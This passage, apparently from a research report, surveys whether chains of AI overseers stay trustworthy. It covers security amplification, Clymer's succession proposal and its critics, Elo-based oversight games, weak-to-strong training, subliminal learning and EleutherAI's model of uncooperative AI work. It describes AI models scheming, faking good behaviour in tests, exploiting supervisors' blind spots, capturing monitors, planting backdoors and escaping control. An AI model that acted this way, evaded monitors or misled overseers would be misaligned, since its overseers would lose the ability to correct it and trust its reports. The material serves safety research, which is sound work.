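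Each of the 16 subquestions must have at least 32 possible origins, which means omitting about 5 bits of information about the original. "Did this valve pass its pressure test?" meets this requirement because it could belong to thousands of plant analyses. "Does the argument on page 212 justify ignoring the third alarm?" fits hardly any other analysis and passes along the suspicious argument intact. Finer splitting makes the requirement stricter. With 1,000 subquestions, each would have to omit about 11 bits.

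The simplest questions, which nobody splits further, must then be safe. Christiano suggests looking for attacks among them. A person who tries one question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, can try about 200,000 a year. Ten people would need 50 years to try 100 million, but he guesses that people who deliberately look for dangerous questions would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling. That would cut the time to between a few weeks and five years. A generating process can also supply many questions at once.

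He felt fairly safe relying on 100 million random questions to contain no attack, fairly unsafe with 10³⁰, and unsure in between. A vocabulary of ten thousand words is enough to make 100 million two-word sequences, so the range he trusts is narrow. Sampling can also miss questions within that range, since a question with a one-in-100-million chance of being picked on each draw has a 37% chance of never coming up in 100 million draws.

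The argument is appealing because it doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. A strong system may understand people far better than they understand themselves, but this doesn't help it if every question it can cause an overseer to see is in a set that people have already tested.

Several steps in this argument are missing, however. Christiano wrote of his measure of complexity that there is "no way that this is the right definition". In a note added to the original 2016 proposal, he said the basic approach still seemed plausible, but it had become clear that meta-execution alone cannot work. He also expected that even if a group could do useful work this way, it would be hard to tell whether splitting the work had made the group more secure.

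Security amplification does not directly protect an overseer from the model it is training, a limitation Christiano states outright and the most important one for an overseer facing a strong system. The technique is meant to remove weaknesses that the chain inherits from people. Each round needs distillation because the group would otherwise grow too large: if 16 members each consult 16 more, and so on, the fifth level has over a million members. Distillation requires an overseer who already understands the new model's behavior well enough to judge it. If the model can mislead the group at that point, the next generation learns from the group's mistaken judgments. Weaknesses that arise in the learning process also remain.

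### Arguments that persuade at every level

Splitting easily stops a magic phrase from working, because the phrase works only when it is whole. A persuasive argument may still work after it is split. Someone eventually has to judge whether the conclusion follows, and Christiano accepts that rearranging the words won't help with that judgment.

He suggests making the judgment more abstract. An overseer would ask whether a conclusion of one kind follows from premises of two other kinds, while other copies hold the contents, rather than read the argument and notice that it feels right. People can often do this for a syllogism. This approach should expose an argument that persuades through vivid language, because someone who saw only a description of the reasoning would have no reason to be convinced.

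An argument might still look convincing in that description, in a description of how people evaluated the description, and so on at every level. Christiano recognises that such an argument would limit security amplification, because more rounds would not make it harder to find. He struggled to think of a plausible example that was also wrong. He suggests that if an argument remains convincing at every level, being convinced by it is no longer clearly a mistake.

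Splitting a question may not protect overseers from capture by framing. In the earlier example, an analysis calls a plant safe if it passes every simulated emergency. The overseer splits the question into 300 smaller ones, one for each simulation, and each copy of the assistant checks its own correctly. The conclusion follows from the premises, and the reasoning is valid however abstractly it is described. The mistake is in the choice of the 300 questions, which the person or model at the top of the tree made before any splitting began. If the analysis suggested those questions, the copies can't notice what it left out, because each sees only its own question.

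A careful top-level overseer could assign one copy to ask what the definition omits. That would help, but the protection would come from the extra question rather than the splitting.

### What nobody sees

Splitting a question among many assistants loses some abilities that depend on seeing the whole. Wei Dai, a longtime critic of the approach, gave translation as an example. A translator has learned from thousands of sentences how to turn French into English but cannot state the rules, and so cannot divide the job among people who each see one word. Christiano accepts this loss and proposes to keep splitting questions, even if the resulting group no longer knows French and has to recommend a dictionary.

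In effect, this replaces the original overseer with a more limited one who can answer only the billion or so most common questions. Christiano hopes that enough copies of this overseer could still reason their way to anything important, and could learn when to consult outside experts whose skills they lack. He compares the set of simple questions and answers to a giant lookup table that serves as a core for all other reasoning. Whether such a small core exists is an open question. The security argument depends on it, because a group that must look at bigger pieces of information to do its work also lets bigger attacks through.

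When a document is split among many assistants, nobody reads all of it. This matters for oversight because many faults show only when separate parts are considered together. An analysis might assume on page 40 that operators will close a valve by hand, and on page 410 that the valve room is full of gas. Each assumption is reasonable on its own. The assistants can catch the conflict if somebody thinks to ask whether those two pages agree, but a 500-page document has 124,750 pairs of pages. Someone reading the whole document could catch it by remembering page 40 when they reached page 410.

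Keeping information apart also slows ordinary coordination. One sceptic compared the arrangement to a company where Alice can reach Bob in another department only by telling her boss, who tells the chief executive, who tells Bob's boss. But the restriction keeps the questions that models face later similar to those they trained on, and few and small enough for people to test in advance. Groups can also have several copies answer the same question by different routes and treat disagreement as a warning, though this catches only errors that the routes do not share.

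### Well-behaved members, badly behaved group

A group of cooperative assistants might not be cooperative as a whole. One reply to Christiano's proposal on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI safety, objected that it builds a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that such a bureaucracy need not behave well. In an example from Christiano, one copy is asked "What does the user want?" and honestly describes the user's values. Another is asked which action would best satisfy those values, and also answers honestly. Neither copy does anything it should have refused to do, but together they form a system that pursues a fixed description of what the user wants and may resist correction if that description is wrong.

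He thinks this will take more than good sense. The people involved would have to understand which kinds of optimisation lead to trouble and avoid setting them up, which he treats as an unsolved theoretical problem.

He also worries about patterns that spread through the group on their own. When one copy uses parts of another's answer in a question to a third, phrases and ideas that tend to get repeated become more common. Over a long computation, this selection might favour patterns that keep themselves going at the expense of the task, even if nobody designed them and no attacker searched for them.

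This can be pictured as a pull towards certain lines of thought. A pattern lasts if people who receive a slightly garbled version tend to restore it when they pass it on. Flashing lights that hypnotised the viewer would spread badly, because any small error would break the effect. Readers would repair an idea that flatters them or suits their profession's outlook without noticing, so it would spread well. The bank regulators Kwak describes held beliefs of roughly this second kind.

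Limits on message length offer less protection than they seem to. It is hard to change somebody's worldview in 280 characters, but the first message only has to interest the reader enough to ask a follow-up question. The next answer can develop the argument further, and the reader assembles it piece by piece through questions that each look harmless.

An opponent outside the group could also search, in ways no human would think of, for an innocuous-looking message that leads some copy deep in the tree to ask a dangerous question. Defenders can reply that the first groups would work on research problems in isolation, where no such opponent could reach them. This reply fails when the group is examining material from a strong system, because the possible opponent then supplies the input.

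One person's character also doesn't settle how a vast group of copies of that person will act. A scrupulous person might behave differently with a trillion dollars, and a group with enormous computing power is in a similar position. If its members became convinced that they could prevent a disaster by giving a misleading answer, and the person they imitate would mislead people in those circumstances, a faithful imitation would too. The principal would then receive a false report from an intermediary that had stopped following instructions, even though it had not sided with the strong system.

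### Experiments with divided work

Ought, a non-profit research group, tested the idea with people instead of models, starting around 2018. In one experiment, programmers worked on a puzzle for ten minutes each and left notes for the next person. Another experiment, reported in 2020, is more relevant to persuasion. Ought prepared short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews, and showed each participant a single step of an argument without the review or the other steps. Participants identified some of the false claims by spotting an implausible step. They also disagreed a great deal about which steps were valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

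The alignment researcher John Wentworth has since said that Ought's attempt "did not work at all". That is harsher than Ought's own account of the film-review experiment, but the results are hard to call encouraging. The participants had only minutes to learn an unfamiliar way of working, so the disagreement may reflect poor instructions as much as a flaw in the idea. On the other hand, the arguments were only a few steps long and were about film reviews, and a strong system would be far better at hiding the weak step.

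Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tried a milder form of splitting when they trained a version of the language model GPT-3 to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one remained. People could judge each step by comparing a summary with the text it summarised, without reading the book. Readers who knew the books then rated the final summaries out of seven. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored six, roughly the average for human-written summaries, and about 15% scored five. Many of the others read like a list of events.

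This was an early success for training on a task too long for the people giving feedback to check in full. Later models can read a whole book at once, so summarising no longer needs the tree, but the experiment still shows how a tree can lose information. A detail that seems trivial in chapter 3 may explain the murder in chapter 40. The model summarising chapter 3 has no basis for keeping it, and once it is dropped, everyone further up the tree judges summaries against text that lacks it. The books were not written to exploit this weakness, but an author who knew how the passages would be divided could place the important facts where each looked trivial.

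### Clymer's case for small steps

The most direct argument about trust in a succession chain took place in 2025, after Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published an essay on how people might safely "pass the buck" to AI. He thinks safety researchers should aim to replace themselves with trustworthy AI agents and leave the problem of much stronger systems to those agents. He argues that human oversight will fade in any case. A researcher whose agents complete 10,000 four-hour tasks a day is nominally supervising the daily output of 5,000 people, and can do little except press the "approve" button.

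Asked for a simple version, Clymer described a chain of simulated researchers. Developers build an AI that faithfully imitates a top researcher doing three months of work. Many copies of it then build and check an imitation of the same researcher doing six months of work. That imitation builds a twelve-month version, and so on, up to decades of work. He suggests that ten researchers with three months each could probably tell whether someone who had worked for six months was as competent as they should be. Because each step is small, no overseer has to judge something very different from itself, and the main remaining danger is a successor that fakes good behaviour during testing.

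Clymer claims that trust can pass along the chain from the people at the start, even though control cannot. By control he means making it impossible for later systems to do harm. Each version controls its successor during modest tasks, then has to trust that successor to build the next version. If the first version is faithful, it will try to make the second faithful too, taking much the same care as the original researcher would have.

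Clymer grants that small errors would accumulate if nobody looked for them, but he argues that faithful successors would look. They could keep a varied population whose members fail in different ways, so that each notices and repairs the others' errors. He compares this to a ball in a bowl, which rolls back to the middle after a small push.

Using a varied population of assistants is another form of reliability amplification, so it also can't correct errors that the members share. Members that drift in different directions can correct one another. But if they all learned from one predecessor and inherited its tolerance for unsupported assumptions about the valves, they would agree about the valves, and a member that objected would look faulty.

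### The dispute over the first link

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. In *All of Eliezer Yudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, a collection of his posts on the forum LessWrong, he asked how people who can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones could justifiably trust an AI's arguments. He imagined that a foundation, Open Philanthropy, believes powerful AI is decades away and holds essay contests to find its mistakes. Its judges keep giving the prize to essays that say the risk is even smaller than the foundation thought. An AI trained on those verdicts would learn to reassure the judges. Other commenters thought he had misrepresented the foundation's forecasts, but the example doesn't depend on those forecasts.

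In this case, the training signal captures the first intermediary, and small steps do not obviously help, because the first model already has the judges' weakness for reassurance when it judges the second. Yudkowsky compared the plan to people with an IQ of 60 controlling people with an IQ of 80, who control others at 100, and so on up to 140, until the first group receives honest reports and runs a government. Clymer accepted the comparison on the condition that "controlling" be changed to "creating".

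Clymer agreed that training models to say what people want to hear would fail. He would instead train them to imitate how people improve their views over time, and would check how a model changes its mind when it sees new evidence. If it does so as reasonably as the most reasonable people, and isn't hiding bad intentions, then letting it think for a long time should lead it to roughly the conclusions those people would have reached. This answers part of the objection, because people can often recognise good reasoning about a question they couldn't have settled themselves. The answer is weaker where the judges' bias affects what they count as reasonable. For example, the judges in the essay contest presumably thought that the reassuring essays had handled the evidence well.

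Yudkowsky also doubted that the chain could start. He does not think developers could train an AI to imitate him successfully without the imitation becoming dangerous, because a mind at that level begins to reflect on itself. Clymer said he would not be surprised if such imitations were dangerous by default. He thinks most of what human researchers need to do is prevent this in the early imitations, and that they can study the problem by experiment.

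Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, focused on what would happen if one of those experiments revealed that the first imitation was scheming. He argued that training against whatever the test detected would probably produce a model that schemes more skilfully, and that the developers mostly wouldn't know whether they had removed the scheming or only the sign of it. He regards this inability to learn from repeated attempts as almost the whole alignment problem. He compared a plan that leaves it out to a nuclear reactor design that covers the cooling towers but not how to stop the uranium going critical.

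Clymer replied that researchers could use one detection tool to check whether training against another had worked. Another participant suggested that developers discard any model that fails the detector's test and train a new one by a different method, instead of training against the detector. This would put much less pressure on the model to fool that test.

Discarding models that fail a test for scheming can be a good safeguard or a nearly useless one, depending on how common scheming is to begin with. Suppose the test catches 90% of schemers and never accuses an honest model. If half of 100 candidate models scheme, 5 schemers and 50 honest models pass, so a model that passes has about a 9% chance of being a schemer. If 99 of the 100 scheme, about 10 schemers and the one honest model pass, and the chance is about 91%. Habryka said he would be very surprised if the first three-month imitation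 were not scheming, while Clymer is uncertain how often it would happen.

Wentworth disputed the step from three months to six. Some calculations have to happen in order because each stage needs the result of the one before, so a thousand helpers can't do them any faster than one. Having the copies work in turn doesn't solve the problem, since each would have to fit everything it had understood into notes for the next. If the developers shrank the tasks until each copy did something as trivial as a single logical operation, the good character of the copies would guarantee nothing about the whole system, just as a computer built from harmless switches can still run a harmful program.

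Clymer conceded that the chain of imitations was probably a very inefficient design and said he had chosen it because it was easy to discuss. He expects developers to instead train agents somewhat smarter than people on tasks with checkable answers, then adjust them for tasks that are harder to check, and he expects those agents to build their successors in much the same way. Wentworth replied that this raises Yudkowsky's question again, because good performance on checkable tasks would have to carry over to judging whether the next generation of AI is safe, and nobody has an answer key for that. Clymer said most of their disagreement was about the final adjustment, where people have to give feedback on work they cannot fully check.

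The chain could also fail without any scheming. One commenter imagined a kind, well-behaved musician who is put in charge of difficult economic decisions and makes a disaster of them. The musician's niceness was sincere, but being nice in an orchestra takes different skills from choosing well for a country, so it was no evidence of the skills the new job required. Clymer answered that developers would have to show separately that their agents had the necessary skills, and that agents who follow instructions would not have to settle new moral problems on their own, at least where the stakes were high. The commenter was not satisfied, because under Clymer's plan, agents are instructed to build the next system, and they would still have to make almost all the decisions about what that system will be like.

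## Does adding intermediate overseers make a chain safer?

Replacing one large step of oversight with several small ones makes each step easier but gives the chain more places to fail. Clymer and his critics argued about small steps without putting numbers on them. In calculations by Engels and colleagues, an extra overseer can make a chain either safer or less safe. But they treat the steps as independent, and capture can spread from one overseer to the next.

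### Oversight as a game with ratings

Engels and colleagues model each step as a game between an overseer and a stronger model that tries to get past it. Both players have Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If the overseer's rating is *G* and its opponent's is *H*, the overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400)).

Equal ratings give the overseer a 50% chance, a lead of 200 points gives it 76%, and a lead of 400 gives it 91%.

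Each model also has a general rating that represents its overall ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. Slightly more general ability doesn't help a model that is too weak to play a particular oversight game, or one that already plays it perfectly. Between those extremes, skill at the game rises roughly linearly with general ability, though it may rise faster for one role than for the other.

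Every step of a succession chain has to succeed, so the chain's chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the first overseer has a general rating of 1,000 and the target, the strongest model in the chain, has 1,400, so the general gap is 400. Each extra point of general ability adds one point of game skill in either role, so the slopes in the formula are equal. The target is exactly as good at evading as the first overseer is at overseeing, so the domain gap is 0 and a single step is an even contest. With an intermediate model at 1,200, the first overseer faces an opponent 200 points weaker at the game than itself, and the intermediate model has the same 200-point lead over the target.

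| Number of steps | Overseer's lead at each step | Chance of success at each step | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 267 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 300 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 360 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

In this example, adding one intermediate overseer helps, but adding more undoes the gain. The lead can never exceed 400 points, so no step has more than a 91% chance of success, and a long enough chain will probably fail at some step.

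The best number of steps depends on how much easier overseeing is than evading for models of equal ability. If the two were equally easy, the target in this example would start 400 points ahead of the first overseer. One step would then succeed 9.1% of the time and two steps 5.8%, so adding an intermediate model would make success less likely. If overseeing were much easier, a target 2,000 points more capable in general than the first overseer might be only 500 points better at evading than that overseer is at overseeing. One step would then succeed 5% of the time, two steps 90%, and five steps 99%. In games that favour overseers very strongly, the best number of steps grows by about one for every 174-point gap in general ability between the first overseer and the target.

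### What four games suggest

To find out which of these situations is realistic, Engels and colleagues had language models play four games against one another, fitted lines to the results, and calculated how well the best chain would do with a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Success of the best chain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right after three rounds | 51.7% |
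| Mafia | As one of five villagers, find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden fault that another model put into a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping in a simulated scenario | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher success rate than the other three games only because guessing works better there. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so debate's 51.7% is barely better than chance. A random player almost never wins the other games. All four rates fall further as the target gets stronger.

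The Backdoor Code figure also depends heavily on the fitted lines. In the games themselves, even the strongest attackers did not succeed much more than 50% of the time against the weakest overseers. The estimate is pessimistic because attackers improved faster than overseers as general ability rose. But the more capable attackers did better because they wrote working backdoors more often, not because they hid them better, and that advantage should run out once nearly all their backdoors work.

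Engels and colleagues measured single steps and multiplied the results instead of running a whole chain. This assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. They also instructed the models to deceive, and a model that became adversarial through training might behave differently. The general ratings are also imperfect because they partly reflect which answers people like.

A developer who keeps building stronger models would need such a chain to work repeatedly. If each use carried a 10% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of keeping control would fall below half after seven uses. Engels and colleagues contrast AI oversight with other dangerous technologies, for which regulators set numerical limits. The US standard for nuclear reactors, for instance, is less than one instance of core damage per 10,000 years of operation.

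### Failures that come together

Dependence between steps could make the product of their success rates higher or lower than the chain's true success rate. In the two-step chain above, each step succeeds 76% of the time. If the steps are independent, both succeed 58% of the time. If the second succeeds exactly when the first does, both succeed 76% of the time. Dependence helps this chain because fewer attempts fail when both steps fail on the same attempts than when they fail on different ones.

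Dependence between overseers' errors has the opposite effect on a panel whose members all review the same item, making the panel less safe. Suppose two checkers read the same analysis of a chemical plant, each misses a dangerous error 24% of the time, and a warning from either is enough to stop the plant from opening. If they err independently, both miss the error 5.8% of the time. If their errors are fully dependent, both miss it 24% of the time, and the second checker adds no protection.

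Partial dependence can do nearly as much damage. Suppose no checker built on a certain model can detect 10% of dangerous errors. Each checker also misses some of the other errors, independently of the other checkers, which brings its total miss rate to 24%. Two checkers together miss 12%, three miss a little over 10%, and adding more can't reduce the rate below 10%. A developer who tested one checker and assumed that all their misses were independent would expect three to miss only 1.4%.

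Because of such shared failures, Bisconti and colleagues think extra layers of supervision are not enough. They also call for different kinds of oversight signal, several independent ways of observing the agents, and a clear separation of authority between supervisors.

### When a flawed successor passes

The product also leaves out cases where an overseer wins its game but still lets a fault through. Suppose a captured checker tolerates unsupported assumptions about safety valves, and its successor passes every test but has the same tolerance. The checker does not regard this tolerance as a fault, so it approves the successor. The calculation counts the approval as a success and assigns the successor the same 76% chance as a sound overseer, although the successor will never catch an error about valves.

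If a tenth of the next model's dangerous errors concern valves, the second step succeeds 68% of the time, and the whole chain 52% of the time instead of 58%. Training that model on the captured checker's verdicts would probably raise the share of dangerous errors that concern valves. If it reached half, the chain would succeed only 29% of the time. The first step's records would look the same in each case.

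Whether successors really inherit faults in this way is a question about training, which the games of Engels and colleagues did not involve.

### Training through intermediate models

Burns and colleagues tested bootstrapping in 2023 with models from the GPT-4 family. They measured how much of a performance gap the strong model closed. A score of 0% means it did no better than its weak supervisor, and 100% means it did as well as it would have if trained on correct answers.

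Burns and colleagues found that on chess puzzles, training a large model directly on a much smaller model's labels worked badly. Bootstrapping through two models of intermediate size improved the result, especially for the largest models. The improvement was small in preliminary tests on ordinary language tasks, and there was none on a task closer to oversight, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. Burns and colleagues think this makes sense, because intermediate models narrow the size gap at each step, and only in chess did a wider size gap reduce the share of the performance gap that the strong model closed. On the preference task, direct training usually closed only about 10% of the performance gap, and adding intermediate models didn't change that.

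The strong models in these experiments agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. Larger models copied fewer. But when the supervisor was much weaker than the model it trained, accuracy on the preference task often rose early in training and then fell as the model learned the supervisor's mistakes. Burns and colleagues reduced the copying on language tasks by rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the share of the performance gap closed from about 25% to nearly 80%.

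A strong successor may discard an overseer's scattered mistakes because it can't find a pattern in them, but a captured overseer's consistent leniency about valves is a pattern, and probably an easy one to learn. Rewarding a successor for confidence would help if it already knew the assumptions were unsound, but it would also make it easier for a flawed successor to override a supervisor that was right.

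*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) reports better results from a longer chain, with a filter between each model and the next. The filter is a small network that reads the teacher's internal activity during each answer and estimates whether the answer is correct. The student trains only on the answers the filter rates highest, then becomes the next teacher. The chain began with a model of 0.6 billion parameters and ended with one of 14 billion, and the task was again solving chess puzzles.

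| How the largest model trained | Puzzles solved |
| --- | --- |
| One step from the smallest model, no filter | 38.1% |
| Chain, no filter | 39.1% |
| One step from the smallest model, with filter | 44.1% |
| Chain, with filter | 48.2% |
| Correct answers, same number of puzzles | 40.0% |

The intermediate models added one percentage point without the filter and about four with it, so they helped much more when their errors were kept out of the training data. The filtered chain also beat training on correct answers. Most of the filter's advantage came from which puzzles it chose. In the one-step case, Uzunoğlu and colleagues kept the filter's chosen puzzles but replaced the teacher's few wrong answers with the official ones, and the result hardly changed.

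The chain experiment measures accuracy in a game where no party benefits from particular mistakes, so it provides little direct evidence about capture. The filter is also a kind of overseer, and it had to be trained on puzzles with known answers. It transferred well to new question sets in the same format but poorly to a different kind of task. Uzunoğlu and colleagues warn that automatic selection could amplify biases in the teacher's internal activity. A filter trained on a captured checker's verdicts would let the valve assumptions through with high confidence.

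### Errors where the supervisor can't see them

Overall accuracy can rise while the remaining errors shift to areas the supervisor knows nothing about. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2024) looked for this in *Super(ficial)-Alignment*. They had weak models teach stronger ones to prefer harmless answers, and added a second training signal. In some runs this signal directly rewarded harmful choices, and in others it taught the model to be helpful, which sometimes conflicts with being harmless.

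The second signal made the strong model get some judgments wrong that it would otherwise have got right. Yang and colleagues' "deception score" is the share of these errors that fell on cases the strong model understood and its supervisor did not, where the supervisor would have no way of noticing them. If the signal caused 100 errors and 40 fell on these cases, the score would be 0.4. A model counted as understanding a case if it was highly confident about it after training on correct labels.

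In the first set of experiments, the scores were all around 0.2 or higher, and some exceeded 0.5 when the supervisor was the smallest model. Scores rose as the gap in ability widened. A stronger model understands more cases that its supervisor does not, so some increase would occur even if losses fell at random. But when Yang and colleagues compared the two increases for one supervisor, the score grew faster than the number of such cases.

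Yang and colleagues suspect that the strong model perceives the limits of its supervisor's knowledge and exploits them, but their results could also arise without any attempt to deceive. Where a supervisor lacks knowledge, its labels are uncertain or often wrong, so another training signal can easily override them. Ordinary training could therefore concentrate the damage in those areas, and the people relying on the supervisor would lose the same protection as if the model had exploited them deliberately.

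Yang and colleagues kept Mistral-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, as the strong system and placed models of various sizes between it and each weak supervisor. Deception scores were consistently lower than with direct supervision, and accuracy improved, probably because the intermediate model's knowledge covers some cases that the weak model's does not. The scores stayed well above zero because the intermediate model's knowledge still has gaps.

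Yang and colleagues also tried training only on correct labels that the weak model gave with high confidence, but the deception scores did not improve. This is a reason for caution about filters like the one in the chess chain, which raised accuracy partly by favouring easier puzzles. A filter that keeps only cases well within the supervisor's knowledge leaves the strong model unsupervised on cases outside it, which is where Yang and colleagues found the deception.

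### Traits in unrelated data

A teacher model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and named it *subliminal learning*. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the procedure in four steps.

1. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, for example by instructing it to love cats.
2. The teacher answers unrelated requests, such as continuing a sequence of numbers.
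3. A student model trains on the requests and answers.
4. Researchers ask the student about subjects related to the trait.

The student often shows a preference for cats too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a version in which researchers removed any visible reference to the trait, trained the student on 10,000 examples, and tested it with 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" An overseer could read all 10,000 number sequences and find nothing objectionable.

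*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) outlines how this can happen. An instruction to love cats shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and the student learns a similar shift while imitating the teacher's numbers. Hidden behaviours planted in the teacher can spread the same way. Tests about favourite animals leave some doubt about what the student has learned, because a model that keeps mentioning owls may have learned to like them or only to mention them.

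*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) later reproduced the main result and found that the strength of the effect depends on the trait, the task and the model. One model, Ministral, did not show it at all. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, a training method that leaves a model's original weights unchanged and adjusts a small set of added ones. If that is right, developers who train all of a model's weights may have less to worry about.

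The effect appears most reliably when teacher and student start from the same base model. This limits the danger in a chain where each overseer is a different, larger model than the last, but the effect is more worrying when a developer trains a new checker from the old one's base model, using the old one's output. These experiments have not shown that leniency towards a strong system, which is a less distinct trait than a love of cats, spreads in the same way. But a developer could not rule this out by inspecting the training data.

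Repeated training can also create a fault that was absent at the start. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), models trained over many rounds on their own answers, starting from safe ones, became highly compliant with harmful requests. Compliance did not rise when the researchers froze the teacher, so that every round used the same 20 safe answers. This suggests that the fault came from letting the teacher change along with its student. The models' scores on unrelated tests of instruction following and mathematics did not decline, so a developer who looked only at those scores would have missed the change. Because the teacher in a succession chain normally changes at every step, developers have a reason to keep an old, well-tested overseer as a fixed point of comparison.

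### A race between oversight and evasion

In a real succession of AI systems, some faults would spread while overseers found and removed others. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, has published a mathematical model of this process, written mainly by David Johnston. The model covers all the work that AI systems do to build the next generation of AI. Some of this work is *cooperative*, meaning that it supports human oversight and tends to produce successors that do the same. The rest is *uncooperative* and tends to produce successors that resist oversight.

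The uncooperative share grows because cooperative systems and people accidentally produce some uncooperative work, called leakage in the model, and because uncooperative work reproduces itself. Monitoring finds part of the problem, and developers fix part of what it finds. Evading monitoring becomes easier as AI systems become more numerous and complex, and uncooperative systems also deliberately work on ways to evade it.

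The central estimates put the uncooperative share at 5% today and leakage at 6.2%. The arithmetic is simplest in the long run, when human work is a negligible part of the total. If 5 of every 100 units of AI work are uncooperative, the 95 cooperative units produce about 6 uncooperative units through leakage, and the 5 uncooperative units produce 5 more, for a total of about 11. Monitoring and repair intercept about a quarter of these, which leaves about 8% of the new work uncooperative, so the share rises from 5%.

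The uncooperative share stops rising at about 25%. At that level, the 75 cooperative units give rise to 4.7 uncooperative ones and the 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, making 29.7. Monitoring and repair now intercept only 19% of these, because there is more evasion and less cooperative work to counter it. That leaves 24 uncooperative units. The total is 96 because developers discard some of the work they intercept, so the uncooperative share is again 25%.

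EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, and fairly modest changes move the result across that line. The share stays below 10% if leakage is half the central estimate, if uncooperative work reproduces itself about 30% less effectively than cooperative work, if there is roughly three times as much monitoring, or if developers fix known problems about six times as fast. Faster repair alone can't push the share much below 8%, because developers can only fix problems they have found. If they fix problems more slowly than in the central estimate, uncooperative work takes over completely.

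In EleutherAI's model, changing the initial uncooperative share, or how much leakage human developers cause, does not change where the share finally settles. This suggests that a trustworthy first overseer is not enough to make the chain trustworthy. Every generation leaks, so the effect of the first one's quality fades, and the outcome depends on whether each generation can find and repair new faults fast enough.

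Many of the numbers are guesses. EleutherAI assumes evasion is twice as effective as monitoring and says it has no strong reason for choosing that ratio. The largest uncertainty is how much of today's misbehaviour can reproduce itself in later models. For its central estimate, EleutherAI assumes that all of it can, because it expects this to become closer to the truth. If only a tenth can, the uncooperative share ends at around 1.5%.

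The model predicts, among other things, that newer audits should find more misbehaviour in the same older AI models. Anthropic's published reports on its models show such a rise, but the AI judge in those audits changed from one report to the next, so a stricter judge could also explain the rise.

Monitoring observed misbehaviour gives only partial warning. When EleutherAI ran the model with many plausible combinations of parameter values, 35% of the runs stayed below the 10% line. Among runs where observed misbehaviour was no higher than today's by the time AI and human work were equal, 60% stayed below the line, compared with 29% of the other runs. Every run that stayed below the line had a counterpart that did not, even though observed misbehaviour in the two runs stayed within two percentage points, so a good record could not establish that a chain was safe.

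EleutherAI notes that uncooperative systems might try to capture cooperative ones, but the equations don't include capture. In the model, uncooperative systems can only reproduce, evade detection and benefit from mistakes. Captured monitors would be worse than absent ones, because they would add to the uncooperative work while developers still counted them as protection.

A capable overseer might also shape its successor on purpose. In AI 2027, a scenario of how advanced AI could escape control, a system called Agent-3 oversees the training of Agent-4, whose internal language it can't understand. Agent-4 turns against its developers and plans to make the next system loyal to itself. To represent this in its model, EleutherAI needed a leakage rate of 90%. Monitoring and repair then both had to improve thirtyfold to keep the uncooperative share near 10%.

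Such a sudden change would at least be visible for a while. Observed misbehaviour rises before it falls, because new uncooperative systems need time to develop ways of hiding. EleutherAI compared this with a gradual path to the same result, in which monitoring was very poor from the beginning, and found no clear rise in observed misbehaviour that could serve as a warning. It considers monitoring that poor unrealistic today, but an intermediary that becomes slightly more lenient with each generation would follow something like the gradual path.

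## Does a debate between two strong systems keep their judge independent?

An overseer who hears from only one party can easily miss what that party leaves out. Debate adds a second strong system that gains by exposing the first one's errors and omissions. The judge, a person or a weaker model, is an intermediary if it reports to someone else. Experiments suggest that an opponent protects judges well when one side could otherwise hide evidence. The benefit is less reliable when the judge can already see all the evidence, and an opponent that shares the first debater's assumptions may add nothing.

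### How the game works

The game that Irving and colleagues proposed has five rules.

1. Both debaters see the question.
2. Each debater gives an answer. The answers may be the same, because nobody has to defend a position they think is false.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge decides which debater gave the most true and useful information.
5. Whatever one debater wins, the other loses, which makes the game zero-sum.

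Suppose two debaters argue about where a traveller should go on holiday, one proposing Alaska and the other Bali. The judge prefers Bali until the Alaska debater points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The Bali debater replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Strong debaters go straight to the point that decides the choice, so the judge doesn't hear every argument about beaches and weather.

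This is why a short debate might settle a question whose full justification is far too long to read. Irving and colleagues proved an idealised version of this. A judge who can do only quick checks can settle questions whose answers have short, checkable proofs when a single perfect advocate presents the case. With two perfect opponents, the same judge can settle a class of problems believed to be much larger, including perfect play in long board games.

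The method works with real judges only if lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as something to test in each setting. In their small test, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two competing debaters chose the pixels. Debaters could select pixels but not fake them, so the test provides little evidence about lying in words.

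### A judge with one adviser

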